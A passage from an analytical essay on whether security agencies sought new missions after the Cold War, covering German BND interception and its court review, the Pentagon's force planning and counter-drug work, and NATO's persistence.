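The BND began searching communications for the new purposes in March 1996. The interior ministry told the court that the BND could screen about 15,000 communications a day, out of roughly 8 million between Germany and other countries. About 700 of these fell under the law, and the BND searched them for terms such as a foreign company's number or the name of a chemical used to make drugs. Staff looked more closely at about 70 and passed no more than 15 to specialists. Computers could automatically search the text of telexes, but not yet telephone calls.

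By August 1998 the BND had evaluated about 5,200 intercepts on weapons proliferation and the arms trade and had passed 17 of them to other agencies, all to customs investigators. It had evaluated only 204 on terrorism and drugs and passed on none. The government had let the orders for terrorism and drugs lapse in spring 1998 because of the poor results.

The 17 cases probably understate what the law could have produced. In July 1995 the court had temporarily raised the level of suspicion the BND needed to pass anything on, and other intercepts may have been useful in its reports to the government. But the decision to stop searching for terrorists and drug smugglers is fairly good evidence that those searches were disappointing, because the government was then defending the law in court and had a strong reason to present it as a success.

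### What the court allowed

The complaints came from a professor who specialised in drug law, two journalists, a man who handled one journalist's calls while she was away, and the publisher of a daily newspaper. They argued that the BND could now listen to people who were not suspected of anything. The professor added that parliament had offered no evidence that organised crime was as dangerous as a war.

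The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, agreed that the new dangers were less serious than an armed attack, but thought most of them were serious enough to justify interception. It allowed interception to detect terrorism, proliferation, drug smuggling and money laundering, as well as the original danger of war. It rejected interception for counterfeiting, which it considered less dangerous than the other crimes on the list, but left parliament free to write a narrower counterfeiting provision.

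The court was much stricter about what the BND could do with the results. It reasoned that the BND could search without suspicion only because the purpose was to give the government general warnings. Once the BND passed someone's name to the police, that person might face an investigation. Parliament therefore couldn't give the BND powers aimed at preventing or prosecuting crime as such.

The court found several faults in the rules for sharing data. The crimes that could justify sharing ranged from some of the gravest to medium-level offences, and vague signs that someone was planning one could be enough. For prosecutions, the court required suspicion as well founded as the police need for an ordinary telephone tap. It also required agencies to label the data so that later users would know it came from interception and was subject to limits. People whose communications the BND had recorded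 had a right to know, unless telling them would defeat the purpose or the BND had immediately destroyed the data as irrelevant. The law had excused the BND from telling them if it destroyed the data within three months. The independent commission that approved interceptions had to be able to check the whole process and needed enough staff to do so.

### Were the agencies looking for work?

| Sign | MI5 and the IRA, 1992 | MI5 and serious crime, 1996 | BND interception, 1994 |
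|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked first? | MI5's leaders | MI5's leaders | The interior minister and the governing parties |
| Who resisted? | The police | The police, then some members of the Lords | Social Democrats, journalists and a law professor |
| What new powers came with the task? | None | Property warrants for serious crime in Britain | Interception for five more purposes, and wider sharing of data |
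| Was the danger real? | Yes, and rising fast | Yes, but it was not new | Yes, though the searches found little on terrorism or drugs |

MI5's campaign for the IRA work was mission-seeking, but the government also had a good reason to want more people working against the IRA. MI5's move into crime is more suspicious because its timing matched changes in MI5's workload more closely than changes in the drug trade. Much of the evidence that MI5 was lobbying comes from its rivals in the police, and Clarke denied in 1993 that MI5 wanted the work. But Rimington publicly argued for it the following year, so the evidence for the later campaign doesn't come only from what the police told journalists.

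The German law seems to have come more from political demand. The BND may have lobbied in private, but Kanther was the one publicly pushing for more, and the searches for terrorists and drug smugglers stopped when they found little. An agency trying to keep every new task would probably have fought to continue them. But the legal power to resume them remained, and the court upheld it a year later.

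The strongest justification for the law was the need to monitor proliferation. German companies had helped other countries to rearm, and the government had been tightening its export controls since 1990. The interior ministry told the court that without its own monitoring, Germany might be accused of ignoring the trade to protect profitable exports. All 17 cases that the BND passed on involved proliferation or the related arms trade.

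The opponents in each country also won different concessions. The British police wanted to protect their own role, and they got control over MI5's crime work. They had less reason to fight over the definition of serious crime, and the test of large numbers became law. In Germany the complainants were people whose calls the BND might record, and the protections they won mostly governed what happened to those recordings.

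## How did the Pentagon replace the Soviet threat?

The Pentagon had far more to lose than MI5 or the BND. At the end of the 1980s it had about 2.1 million people on active duty and a budget of nearly $300 billion a year, most of it planned around a possible war with the Soviet Union. Over the next few years it took on two substitute missions, preparing for regional wars against countries such as Iraq and North Korea and fighting drug smuggling. Military planners came up with the focus on regional wars, while Congress had ordered the military into the drug fight against its wishes, before the Cold War ended.

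### The Base Force

Pentagon planners began preparing for a war with Iraq before they had lost the Soviet Union as an enemy. *The Development of the Base Force, 1989-1992* (Jaffe, 1993) traces the change to 1987, when the Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior officer, first tried to give regional wars more weight. By 1989, its planners thought they should prepare for an Iraqi attack into the Arabian Peninsula. Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's head of policy, wanted to keep planning for a Soviet attack in that region. They compromised by planning for an Iraqi attack with Soviet air cover, and the Pentagon issued the plan in January 1990. Iraq invaded Kuwait about six months later, without Soviet help.

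The size of the new force came from a separate budget forecast. In the autumn of 1988, budget analysts on the Joint Staff talked to congressional staff and White House budget officials, and concluded that defence funding would fall by about 25 percent in real terms over five years. The defence secretary's office expected a fall of only about 10 percent. The analysts began a confidential study of what to cut, which they called the "Quiet Study".

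Colin Powell became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top military post, in October 1989. He combined a second version of the study with his own ideas and called the result the *Base Force*. It would cut the active forces from 2.1 million people to 1.6 million, the army from 18 active divisions to 12, and the navy from 551 ships to about 450.

Powell refused to work out these numbers from a list of enemies. He told his commanders in February 1990 that nobody could predict where the United States would have to fight, so they should start from what it needed to remain a superpower. Montgomery Meigs, a colonel on the Joint Staff, then checked whether the forces already proposed could win wars in which the Soviet Union took no part. Where they fell short, he changed the mix but kept the total near 1.5 million.

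Powell asked for less than the heads of the services wanted, unlike the bureau head in Niskanen's model, who asks for as much as the sponsor will pay. The service heads resisted him for months. General Alfred Gray, who led the Marine Corps, argued that geography had determined the size of his service, so the end of the Soviet threat was no reason to shrink it. Gray wanted 180,000 marines, and Powell let him have 159,000 instead of 150,000.

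But Powell was also trying to limit the cuts. He thought Congress would cut more deeply if the military didn't plan its own reductions, and he chose the word "base" to suggest a minimum. Admiral Frank Kelso, the head of the navy, liked the plan partly because it might serve as an "anchor" against further reductions. Jaffe worked for the chairman's history office and Powell wrote her foreword, so her account may overstate his foresight, though she does report that by August 1990 he recognised that his intended minimum had become a maximum.

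President Bush announced the new strategy on 2 August 1990, just after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The invasion supported the argument that regional wars were still a danger, but it drew attention away from the speech and spoiled Powell's plans for a publicity campaign.

### "I'm running out of demons"

Powell made his most famous remark about the missing enemy after the Gulf War. "I'm running out of demons. I'm running out of villains," he told the Army Times in an interview published on 8 April 1991. He said he was down to Fidel Castro of Cuba and Kim Il Sung of North Korea.

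The Seattle Times' *Powell* (1991) reported that Powell was arguing it was safe to cut the Pentagon's budget by 3 percent in each of the next five years, although the quotation sounds like an admission that the Pentagon needed enemies to justify that budget. He said he would be "very surprised if another Iraq occurred", because Iraq had spent $50 billion or $60 billion over 10 or 12 years and few countries had that much to spend on arms.

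The newspaper reported that some analysts thought the same reasoning could support much deeper cuts. Powell said even the reduced force could win another war like the one against Iraq, though it would take longer. If another such war was so unlikely, it wasn't obvious why the country needed 12 army divisions to fight it.

### Two wars at once

In March 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defence secretary, began a study of what forces the country needed. Aspin (1993), in *Report on the Bottom-Up Review*, concluded that the United States should be able to win two major regional conflicts "nearly simultaneously". His two illustrative scenarios were an attack by a rearmed Iraq on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and a North Korean attack on South Korea.

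Aspin gave two reasons for the standard. If the United States could fight only one war, a second government might attack its neighbour while American forces were busy elsewhere. Forces for two wars would also give a margin of safety if a single enemy proved stronger than expected.

His planners first estimated what one war would require, then roughly doubled it. They allowed some expensive aircraft, such as the B-2 bomber, to move from the first war to the second. The table compares their estimates with the Base Force and the force Aspin chose.

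| | Base Force | One regional war | Two regional wars | Aspin's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active army divisions | 12 | 4–5 | 8–10 | 10 |
| Air force fighter wings, including reserves | 26 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Aircraft carriers | 12 | 4–5 | 8–10 | 11, plus 1 in reserve |

The army and air force figures match the two-war standard closely. The navy kept more carriers than the standard required because Aspin also counted the ships needed to patrol overseas in peacetime.

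Aspin described the new enemies as "rogue leaders" who wanted to dominate their regions and were seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. American officials also used the term *rogue states*, which had no legal definition. In 1994 Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, named Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as "backlash states". Both of Powell's remaining villains were on the list, although Cuba could hardly have started a major regional war.

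Iraq and North Korea were more plausible opponents. Aspin's planners expected a regional aggressor to have between 400,000 and 750,000 troops and 2,000 to 4,000 tanks. North Korea already had an army that size. Iraq would have had to rebuild much of the army it lost in 1991 while under international sanctions, which would have been expensive for the reasons Powell had given.

Aspin's list of dangers went well beyond rogue states. It included the possible failure of democratic reform in Russia and the weakness of the American economy, which he thought was perhaps the most important danger. Part of his answer was to spend less on defence. That is an unusual proposal for an agency seeking new missions, though listing the economy as a danger might look like an attempt to claim one.

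### Did the threats or the force come first?

Critics suspected that Aspin's planners had started with a budget and worked backwards to the forces it would allow. *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) recounts that Aspin announced a large budget cut in March 1993 without calculating how it would affect the forces. The Bottom-Up Review was supposed to work that out afterwards.

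According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first analysis called for a larger force than Clinton's budget could pay for. Aspin then considered a cheaper standard called "win-hold-win", in which American forces would win one war while holding back the enemy in another until reinforcements arrived. After criticism, he adopted the two-war standard. The magazine's publisher, an association that supports the air force, had reasons to dislike his cuts. But the order of events still suggests that he wasn't responding to changes in the threat, because the armies of Iraq and North Korea can't have changed much in those few months.

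In 1994 David Isenberg argued in a Cato Institute paper that the planning exercise preserved the status quo by exaggerating the dangers. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that liberal critics thought the standard was a holdover from the Cold War and poorly suited to smaller conflicts such as those in Rwanda and Haiti. Conservatives complained that Clinton's budget couldn't pay for two wars. William Perry, who had succeeded Aspin as defence secretary, conceded that it would be several more years before the military could fight both.

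Aspin's force was smaller than Powell's, which counts against the idea that the planners invented the standard to keep the forces they already had. Aspin also allowed only four or five army divisions for each future war, with two more if the fighting went badly, whereas the United States had sent about seven to the Gulf in 1991. He expected better weapons, and equipment stored near the likely battlefields, to make up much of the difference.

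The better criticism is that the two-war standard made further cuts hard to justify. Aspin's second reason, the margin of safety, would still have applied if Iraq and North Korea had disarmed, because some unknown enemy might always be stronger than expected. He wrote that he and his colleagues had decided on the standard "early" in the study, so most of the later analysis was about how to meet it. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the Pentagon's assumptions in a 1995 report but did not review its reasons for choosing two wars.

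The regional threats better explain what kinds of forces Aspin wanted than how many. The possibility of a short-notice war in Korea or the Gulf was a good reason to buy transport aircraft and store tanks overseas. But the choice to plan for two wars rather than one, or rather than win-hold-win, depended more on how much risk the government would accept and how much it would spend. Making that choice isn't dishonest, since every government has to decide how much protection to pay for, but a government shouldn't present its decision as a measurement of the threat.

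### Congress drafts the military

Congress began the drug mission with the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1989, which became law in September 1988. The act made the Pentagon the lead federal agency for detecting and monitoring drug smuggling by air and sea. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit Report on DoD's Support to U.S. Drug Interdiction Efforts* (1991), it authorised $200 million for this task, another $60 million for linking communications and intelligence systems, and $40 million for drug work by the National Guard, the part-time forces that state governors normally command.

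Senior officers had resisted counter-drug work for years. They worried that it would distract their troops from training for war, that nobody could win a war on drugs, and that soldiers would end up doing police work. Schnaubelt (1994) writes in *Can the Military's Effectiveness in the Drug War Be Measured?* that one might say the Pentagon was dragged into it "kicking and screaming". Larry Hopkins, a congressman who wanted a larger military role, said the services would have to "lace up their combat boots and get involved".

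The military watched for suspicious ships and aircraft and reported them to the Coast Guard, the Customs Service or the police, who then tried to catch them. It also lent equipment and trained police officers at home and abroad. Congress didn't ask soldiers to arrest anyone. Since 1878 the Posse Comitatus Act had generally prohibited the use of federal troops to enforce civilian law.

In September 1989 Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, publicly called fighting drugs "a high priority national security mission". Congress had assigned the Pentagon this work about a year earlier, and the Berlin Wall opened two months later. In December American troops invaded Panama, partly because of its ruler's alleged drug trafficking, and the White House decided to station an aircraft carrier group off Colombia. A paper for the Cato Institute warned that a drug war across the Americas might replace the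 Cold War.

The Pentagon announced its expanded anti-drug plans in March 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Plans $877-Million Anti-Drug Effort*, surveillance aircraft would fly 220 percent more hours in the Caribbean than in 1989, and the number of ships on patrol would rise by about 80 percent. The plan also included a line of 15 sensor-carrying balloons along the southern border. Stephen Duncan, who ran the Pentagon's drug programme, called the plan "substantially more of the same". He warned that no one could judge the military's contribution by counting arrests or seizures.

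The Pentagon's spending on drug enforcement did grow, but the usual figures exaggerate the increase. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported a rise from $300 million in fiscal 1989 to over $1 billion in fiscal 1991. The first figure is the amount Congress had authorised for the new tasks, and the actual cost that year was $438.8 million. The second includes ordinary military operations that happened to help with drug enforcement. In the early years, some commands also wrongly listed other needs as drug-related. One would expect such relabelling from units with budgets to fill, though the Pentagon's own drug coordinator noticed it and tried to stop it in 1990.

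### Did it reduce the supply of drugs?

The auditors praised the military's progress but found that it had no adequate way to measure its effectiveness. Schnaubelt, a researcher at the National Interagency Counterdrug Institute, tried to explain why effectiveness was so hard to measure.

The obvious measures of drug interdiction are ambiguous. Seizures may rise because law enforcement has improved, or because smugglers are sending more drugs. Prices should rise if drugs become scarce, but higher prices also attract new smugglers, some of whom will accept losses at first to learn the business. Even if drug use fell, nobody could say how much radar flights had contributed.

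Schnaubelt used a model by Peter Reuter, Gordon Crawford and Jonathan Cave of the RAND research organisation to show a more basic problem. To stop a smuggler, the authorities must detect and identify the aircraft, pursue it and catch it. If we treat detection and identification as one step:

chance of interception = chance of detection × chance of pursuit × chance of capture

In fiscal 1990 the military detected 6,729 suspected smuggling aircraft. Law enforcement agencies pursued 661 of them, just under 10 percent, and intercepted 49, or about 7 percent of those they pursued. At these rates, even if the military had detected every smuggler, the agencies would have caught only about 7 in every 1,000. The military had greatly improved detection, but the police and Customs didn't have the people or aircraft to keep up.

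These figures probably make the programme look a little worse than it was. Some of the 6,729 suspects may have been innocent, another 24 flights turned back, and an unknown number of smugglers may never have taken off. Still, more radar could have done little without more pursuit, and the General Accounting Office told Congress in 1993 that detection was not the programme's main weakness.

Schnaubelt also cited a RAND model by Peter Rydell and Susan Everingham. They estimated that to reduce cocaine consumption by 1 percent, the government would have to spend an extra $34 million on treatment, $246 million on domestic enforcement, $366 million on interdiction or $783 million in the countries where cocaine was produced. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but interdiction would have to be more than ten times as effective per dollar as estimated to match treatment.

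He concluded that it might never be possible to show how military support affected the drug supply, but that this didn't prove the effort worthless. Reuter and his colleagues also doubted that military support would reduce drug use much, but they thought it might show other governments that the United States took the problem seriously. Schnaubelt replied that a government could use this argument to defend any amount of spending, whatever the results.

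### Did the Pentagon want the work?

Some people thought the Pentagon changed its mind about drugs once it saw the Soviet threat fading. Charles Oliver, a journalist at the libertarian magazine Reason, noticed that the Pentagon asked for a larger role in drug work a few days after Cheney said he would scale back defence spending. William Taylor, an analyst at a Washington research centre, openly advised military leaders to tell Congress that drug work was a reason not to cut more troops.

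The timing gives this suspicion some support, but the military's resistance to anti-drug work counts against it. Newspapers that Schnaubelt cites reported in January 1992 that the Pentagon had rejected an anti-drug role the White House wanted, and in February that the military was seeking a smaller one. The Soviet Union had dissolved only weeks earlier, and military leaders desperate for a replacement threat would hardly have refused one then.

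Funding for drug work was also too small to replace the Soviet mission. At a little over $1 billion, it was less than half a percent of the defence budget, and Schnaubelt suspected that it came out of training and equipment the services would have preferred. It fell from $1,140.7 million in fiscal 1993 to an estimated $868.2 million in 1994. A few units and contractors may have depended on the drug mission, but no one could have used it to justify ten army divisions. Aspin wrote in the Bottom-Up Review that operations such as drug enforcement were unlikely to determine the size of the general forces.

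Congress had imposed the drug mission, but the military shaped it to suit itself. Law enforcement agencies wanted more translators, mechanics and intelligence analysts. The Pentagon provided some, but it spent most of the money on ships, radar and aircraft. Schnaubelt thought that commanders who didn't know what would work fell back on familiar methods, such as tracking smugglers with F-16 radar. This fits Wilson's view that agencies prefer tasks resembling their old ones. The mission also kept some Cold War equipment in use.

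### Retreat, and the boat strikes

The Pentagon retreated from drug work again under Donald Rumsfeld. At his confirmation hearing in January 2001, he said that the drug problem was overwhelmingly one of demand, which suggested that catching smugglers would do little good. The attacks of September 2001 gave the Pentagon a much larger mission, and in 2002 it began to move resources from drug work to counterterrorism. By 2005 the navy's patrol aircraft were flying far fewer hours over the smuggling routes, partly because they were wearing out.

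Congress kept the programme and widened what it could do. Under a law first passed for fiscal 2004, units with counter-drug money can sometimes help other agencies fight terrorism and organised crime, even if no drugs are involved. Such help is only a small part of the programme's work, according to *Drug Interdiction and Counter-Drug Activities, Defense* (2026), by the Department of War (the older name that the Trump administration has used for the Department of Defense since September 2025). The wider remit is still a clear case of mission creep, and Congress again approved it.

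In 2025 the military went from watching smugglers to killing people it accused of smuggling. On 2 September it destroyed a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people who President Trump said were bringing drugs from Venezuela. Similar strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year and continued in 2026. The administration said the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, some of which it had designated as terrorist organisations. Many legal scholars called the strikes unlawful killings.

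This was a far larger change than anything Cheney had proposed. In 1990 a military planner had assured reporters that American warplanes would fire on suspected traffickers only in self-defence. The Reagan administration had successfully opposed a bill that would have let the military shoot down suspected smugglers who refused to land.

A worsening drug problem doesn't explain the change well. The Department of War's budget document gives an estimate of about 71,500 overdose deaths in the year to October 2025, 17 percent fewer than a year earlier. Health officials credited treatment, wider use of a drug that reverses overdoses, and changes in the drug supply. Synthetic opioids such as fentanyl were still a leading cause, and the document identifies two Mexican cartels as the main producers. Fentanyl mostly enters the United States by land, while boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific are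 more likely to carry cocaine.

There is also little sign that military leaders asked for the strikes, which the president ordered. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who commanded American forces in the region, announced in October 2025 that he would retire after less than a year in the post. News organisations reported that he had raised concerns about the strikes, but the Pentagon denied this.

The department hasn't used the drug mission to ask for a larger counter-drug budget either. It requested $904 million for fiscal 2026, less than the $1,110 million it received the year before. Congress added $244 million, most of it for National Guard programmes in the states, bringing the total to $1,149 million. That is almost the same cash amount as in 1993, but less than half after adjusting for inflation. The account doesn't cover the pay of active-duty troops, so it understates what the military spends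 on drug operations, including the strikes. For fiscal 2027 the department has asked for $918 million and proposed cutting the National Guard's main drug programme from $305 million to $117 million.

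## Why did NATO survive the loss of its enemy?

After the Soviet threat disappeared, the Pentagon still had a country to defend, but NATO had only a treaty among sixteen governments, any of which could leave with a year's notice. Several well-known scholars expected it to wither. Instead it fought in the Balkans and Afghanistan, doubled its membership, and eventually went back to preparing for an attack from Moscow.

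### The prediction that NATO would end

Most scholars who expected NATO to end were *realists*. Realists think that states have to protect themselves because no world government will, and that they form alliances because they fear the same enemy. Once that enemy is gone, each member has less reason to pay for the others' defence and may start to worry about what the others will do next.

In *Back to the Future*, published in the summer of 1990, Mearsheimer explored what would happen if Soviet, American and British troops all left central Europe. In his scenario, NATO and the Warsaw Pact dissolved or persisted only on paper. He noted that the Bush administration wanted to keep NATO but had not clearly explained why. It seemed to want the alliance partly to restrain Germany, and he doubted that a united Germany would accept that for long. He didn't claim the scenario was inevitable, and he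 didn't welcome it, because he thought it would make war in Europe more likely.

Kenneth Waltz, probably the most influential realist of his generation, was firmer. He recalls in Waltz (2000), *NATO expansion*, that he had expected the alliance to dwindle and ultimately disappear, as four earlier coalitions had done after victory, two against Napoleon and one in each world war. The German journalist Josef Joffe made the same point in *Is There Life After Victory?* (1995). He wrote that the league against Napoleon had unravelled by 1822 and the one against imperial Germany by 1920, and that the Soviet-American partnership outlived Hitler by only a few months.

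These precedents were weaker than they looked, because all were wartime coalitions and none had trained under a joint command through forty years of peace.

### From one threat to many risks

NATO's leaders met in Rome in November 1991 and published a *Strategic Concept*, a statement of the alliance's purpose and how it planned to use its forces. NATO said the "monolithic, massive and potentially immediate threat" of its first forty years had disappeared, but that it still faced "risks" that were hard to predict. The main risk was that economic hardship, ethnic rivalries and border disputes in central and eastern Europe might lead to wars that spilled over into member countries. The leaders admitted that these tensions should not directly threaten any member if they stayed limited.

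The allies still treated Soviet military strength as the most significant factor in the European balance, although the Soviet Union would dissolve seven weeks later. They also insisted that the new situation did not change NATO's purpose. That claim was defensible because the treaty of 1949, like the act that created the CIA, never mentions the Soviet Union. Article 5 commits members to defend each other against any attacker, and Article 4 lets them consult about any threat to their security.

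NATO's leaders promised in the 1991 text that "none of its weapons will ever be used except in self-defence". Less than four years later, NATO aircraft were bombing Bosnian Serb forces that had not attacked any member.

### "Out of area or out of business"

An *out-of-area operation* is a NATO military operation outside the territory of its members. The alliance avoided these during the Cold War because most members feared that quarrels over distant conflicts would damage their agreement about the Soviet Union. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, thought that NATO could no longer be so cautious. In *NATO* (Lugar, 1993), a speech at the US State Department on 2 August 1993, he argued that the alliance had to go "out of area or out of business".

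He developed the argument in September, after a two-week trip that included Croatia and Macedonia. *Expanded NATO Membership "Ripe for Discussion"* (Shevis, 1993) reports him saying that the Soviet menace had receded and "now, the threat comes in other forms". He wanted NATO to redesign its mission and admit new members, starting with Poland. If it did not, he warned, the stable Europe that Americans took for granted might unravel, and American exports would suffer.

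The slogan sounds like an open admission that NATO was looking for a mission, since it presents a new task as a way for the alliance to survive. But Lugar didn't work for NATO, and he may simply have been giving a reasonable warning that voters would stop paying for an alliance that ignored the only wars then being fought in Europe.

NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, did have an institution to protect. In a speech in Washington that October, printed in NATO's *Secretary General Worner* (1993), he said that events had overtaken the slogan, because NATO was already operating outside its members' territory and was "very much in business". He said NATO had been obliged to accept two new missions, managing crises and projecting stability to the east. He also told his audience that they needed NATO to deal with weapons proliferation, mass migration and extremism, and that it was urgent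 to stop defence budgets falling. This appeal fits Niskanen's theory, but Wörner could not launch an operation without the agreement of every member government.

### Bosnia and Kosovo

NATO's members were slow to agree to new missions. War broke out in Bosnia in the spring of 1992, and for the first year NATO did very little. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, interviewed American officials who had worked on NATO policy at the time. They said that both politicians and officers were deeply reluctant to give up preparing for collective defence, the only thing NATO had ever practised. The delay suggests that NATO was not looking for any work it could get.

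In 1993 NATO began enforcing a naval embargo and a ban on military flights over Bosnia, and in February 1994 its aircraft shot down four Serb planes, the first combat in its history. Air strikes on ground targets needed approval from both NATO and the United Nations, and the UN rarely gave it. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town under UN protection, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

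Joffe, writing that summer, concluded that NATO was bound to fail at this kind of work. He thought it had lasted so long because it "did not have to do anything". He compared it to a savings society whose members pay their dues but never have to agree on how to spend the money. Deterring a Soviet attack suited such an alliance because all the members wanted the same thing and none had to fight. In Bosnia they had to decide repeatedly what risks to take for interests they didn't share.

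Within weeks NATO proved him at least partly wrong. From the end of August it bombed Bosnian Serb forces for about three weeks, while Croatian and Bosnian government troops advanced on the ground. The two sides reached a peace agreement at Dayton, Ohio, in November. NATO sent about 60,000 troops to enforce it, and the war did not start again. But the allies had taken more than three years to act, and by then about 100,000 people had died.

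In March 1999 NATO went further and began a 78-day bombing campaign against Serbia to stop its attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. It acted without UN Security Council approval and over strong Russian objections. In the middle of the campaign, the members met in Washington to celebrate the alliance's fiftieth anniversary and approved a new Strategic Concept. The table compares its list of dangers (NATO, 1999) with the earlier one.

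| | 1991 concept | 1999 concept |
|---|---|---|
| Large attack on members | No longer the focus of strategy, but Soviet forces still matter most | Highly unlikely, though possible in the longer term |
| Trouble nearby | Economic hardship, ethnic rivalries and border disputes in central and eastern Europe | The same, plus failed reforms, human rights abuses and the break-up of states |
| Weapons | Weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles | The same, plus their use by groups other than states |
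| Wider risks | Terrorism, sabotage and loss of vital resources | The same, plus organised crime, uncontrolled migration and attacks on information systems |

The members also changed their list of fundamental tasks, dropping "to preserve the strategic balance within Europe" and adding crisis management and partnership with other countries. NATO had by then been managing a crisis in Bosnia for six years, so the new text mostly described what the alliance was already doing. This was mission creep, though all the member governments had approved each step. The longer list of risks matters less than it might seem, because for organised crime and migration the members promised only to consult each other and coordinate their responses where appropriate.

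### Afghanistan

On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, NATO invoked Article 5, its mutual defence clause, for the only time so far. Few people in 1949 had expected Europeans to come to America's aid. The United States ran its first campaign in Afghanistan largely without NATO, but in August 2003 the alliance took command of the international force in Kabul. That force later spread across the country and grew to about 130,000 troops. Its combat mission ended in 2014, and the last allied troops left in 2021 as the Taliban returned to power.

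Lugar later worried about the results of his own advice. In the Atlantic Council's *Congressional Perspective on the Future of NATO* (2009), he called it remarkable that NATO was fighting 3,000 miles from Europe. But he complained that some allies kept finding reasons not to send troops, or restricted what their troops could do, while others suffered heavy losses. Once NATO had to use its forces, its members disagreed much as Joffe had predicted.

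Lugar had also tried to make energy security a NATO mission. At a NATO summit in 2006, he suggested that Article 5 should oblige members to help an ally whose energy supply was deliberately cut off. He saw little difference between an invasion and a gas cut-off in midwinter. This was an attempt at securitization, and the allies accepted only a modest version, adding energy to their planning and intelligence work. His worry about Russian gas looks more justified now than it did then.

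### Was it the staff?

Some people have explained NATO's survival in the same way as the polio charity's. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz writes, "Create an organization and it will find something to do." He mentions the charity, along with the 2,640 officials at NATO headquarters in 1993, most of whom presumably wanted to keep their jobs.

He didn't think this was the main explanation, and neither did Robert McCalla, a political scientist who compared three kinds of theory. In *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, McCalla (1996) found that realism was good at explaining why alliances form but less good at explaining why NATO survived. Theories of organisations added that NATO, like other organisations, tried hard to preserve itself, but it could survive only as long as its members wished. He found the rest of the answer in theories of international institutions. NATO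 was one part of a much broader relationship among its members, which covered many issues and levels of government, so they still had reasons to work together after losing one shared problem.

A related view is that the members had come to see themselves as a community of democracies. Risse-Kappen argues that realism doesn't clearly predict whether an alliance like NATO will last, and that this shared identity explains more. The identity probably helped NATO survive in the 1990s, but it can't have been essential before then, because Portugal was a dictatorship when it signed the treaty in 1949, and Greece and Turkey stayed in NATO through periods of military rule.

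### Assets that NATO could reuse

Celeste Wallander asked which of NATO's assets would still be useful without the Soviet Union. She counted an institution's rules and procedures as assets, along with its equipment. Some assets are general, like the polio charity's volunteers, and others are specific, like an iron lung. She reasoned that members would keep an institution if adapting its assets to their new problems took fewer resources than building a new one.

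NATO's best general asset was its joint military command in Belgium, where thousands of officers from different countries had learned to plan operations together. Its members also used common technical standards. One official said that without these "the nozzles would not fit", meaning that one country's fuel hoses would not connect to another's vehicles. Another asset was a habit of reaching decisions. The secretary general could circulate a proposal and say that he would go ahead unless somebody objected. Governments disliked being the first to object, so these proposals tended to pass.

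Other assets were specific to defending against a Soviet attack, such as the nuclear weapons based in Europe and the big armies waiting in West Germany. If Wallander was right, NATO should have given these up and reused the general ones, and in the 1990s it largely did. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and the European members cut their forces by more than 500,000. NATO reduced its nuclear weapons in Europe by 80 percent. It kept 70 to 90 percent of its units ready to fight within two days in 1990, but by 1999 only 35 to 60 percent were ready within thirty days.

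Meanwhile the planners took the old command into Bosnia and divided the country into national sectors, as they had once divided West Germany. NATO also set up a programme of joint exercises with countries that weren't members. Its founders meant to call it Partnership for Peacekeeping, but after eighteen American soldiers died on a peacekeeping mission in Somalia they changed the name to Partnership for Peace. Allied officers were reluctant to share standards they had kept secret from these countries for forty years, but they gave way once it was clear the exercises wouldn't work otherwise.

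Wallander also found that some of NATO's purposes had never involved the Soviet Union. West Germany had agreed not to create its own general staff and to put its forces under NATO command, which reassured its neighbours. NATO membership also helped prevent war between Greece and Turkey. Members still wanted these benefits after 1991, and they feared a return to separate national defence policies.

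Her evidence is limited to a single case, as she acknowledged, and most of the fifteen American officials and one analyst she interviewed had worked on the changes they were describing. It is also hard to say in advance which assets are general, and a researcher who waits to see what an institution reuses will always find that it had general assets.

The biggest gap is that the command in Belgium doesn't fully explain why the allies kept NATO before they had a use for it like the one in Bosnia in 1995. It explains only why they could use NATO once that need arose. The officials agreed that in the early 1990s NATO had persisted through inertia and a general feeling that it must not be allowed to disappear.

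### American power

Waltz thought that NATO lasted because the United States wanted it to, and that it had become a way of prolonging America's grip on the foreign and military policies of European states. He pointed out that when France and Germany considered building a separate European defence organisation in 1991, an American under-secretary of state wrote to warn the European allies against taking independent positions on defence. Robert Hunter, the American ambassador to NATO from 1993 to 1998, said something similar in friendlier words. The first goal that Hunter (2002) listed for the new alliance in *NATO* was to ensure that the United States remained a "European power".

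Wallander agreed that American leadership was central in the early years, but she doubted that it was enough. She pointed out that the European Union also grew much stronger in the 1990s, although Washington was at best indifferent to it. This comparison is weak because the United States was NATO's most powerful member but doesn't belong to the European Union. Her better argument was that without the structure built during the Cold War, Washington could not have created NATO's assets in the 1990s and might not even have tried.

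Waltz's account has a different problem. He had predicted that NATO would fade because its enemy had gone, and when it didn't, he blamed his mistake on "an underestimation of America's folly". A theory that allows for folly can explain NATO's survival as easily as its decline. The word "grip" also leaves out how many Europeans wanted the Americans to stay. Joffe thought everybody "from Lisbon to Lodz" did, including the French, who wanted a counterweight to Germany and Russia.

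### Two alliances that died

One way to test these explanations is to look at alliances that ended. The Warsaw Pact, which the Soviet Union founded in 1955, dissolved in July 1991. The United States and seven other countries founded the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) in 1954 to contain communism in Asia, and it closed in June 1977.

| | NATO after 1991 | Warsaw Pact | SEATO |
|---|---|---|---|
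| Had the founding threat gone? | Yes | Not formally, since NATO still existed | No, it had grown |
| Did the strongest member want to keep it? | Yes | Not enough to use force | No |
| Did the other members? | Yes | No | Few did |
| Could members reuse its assets? | Yes, many of them | Some, but Moscow controlled them | There were few to reuse |

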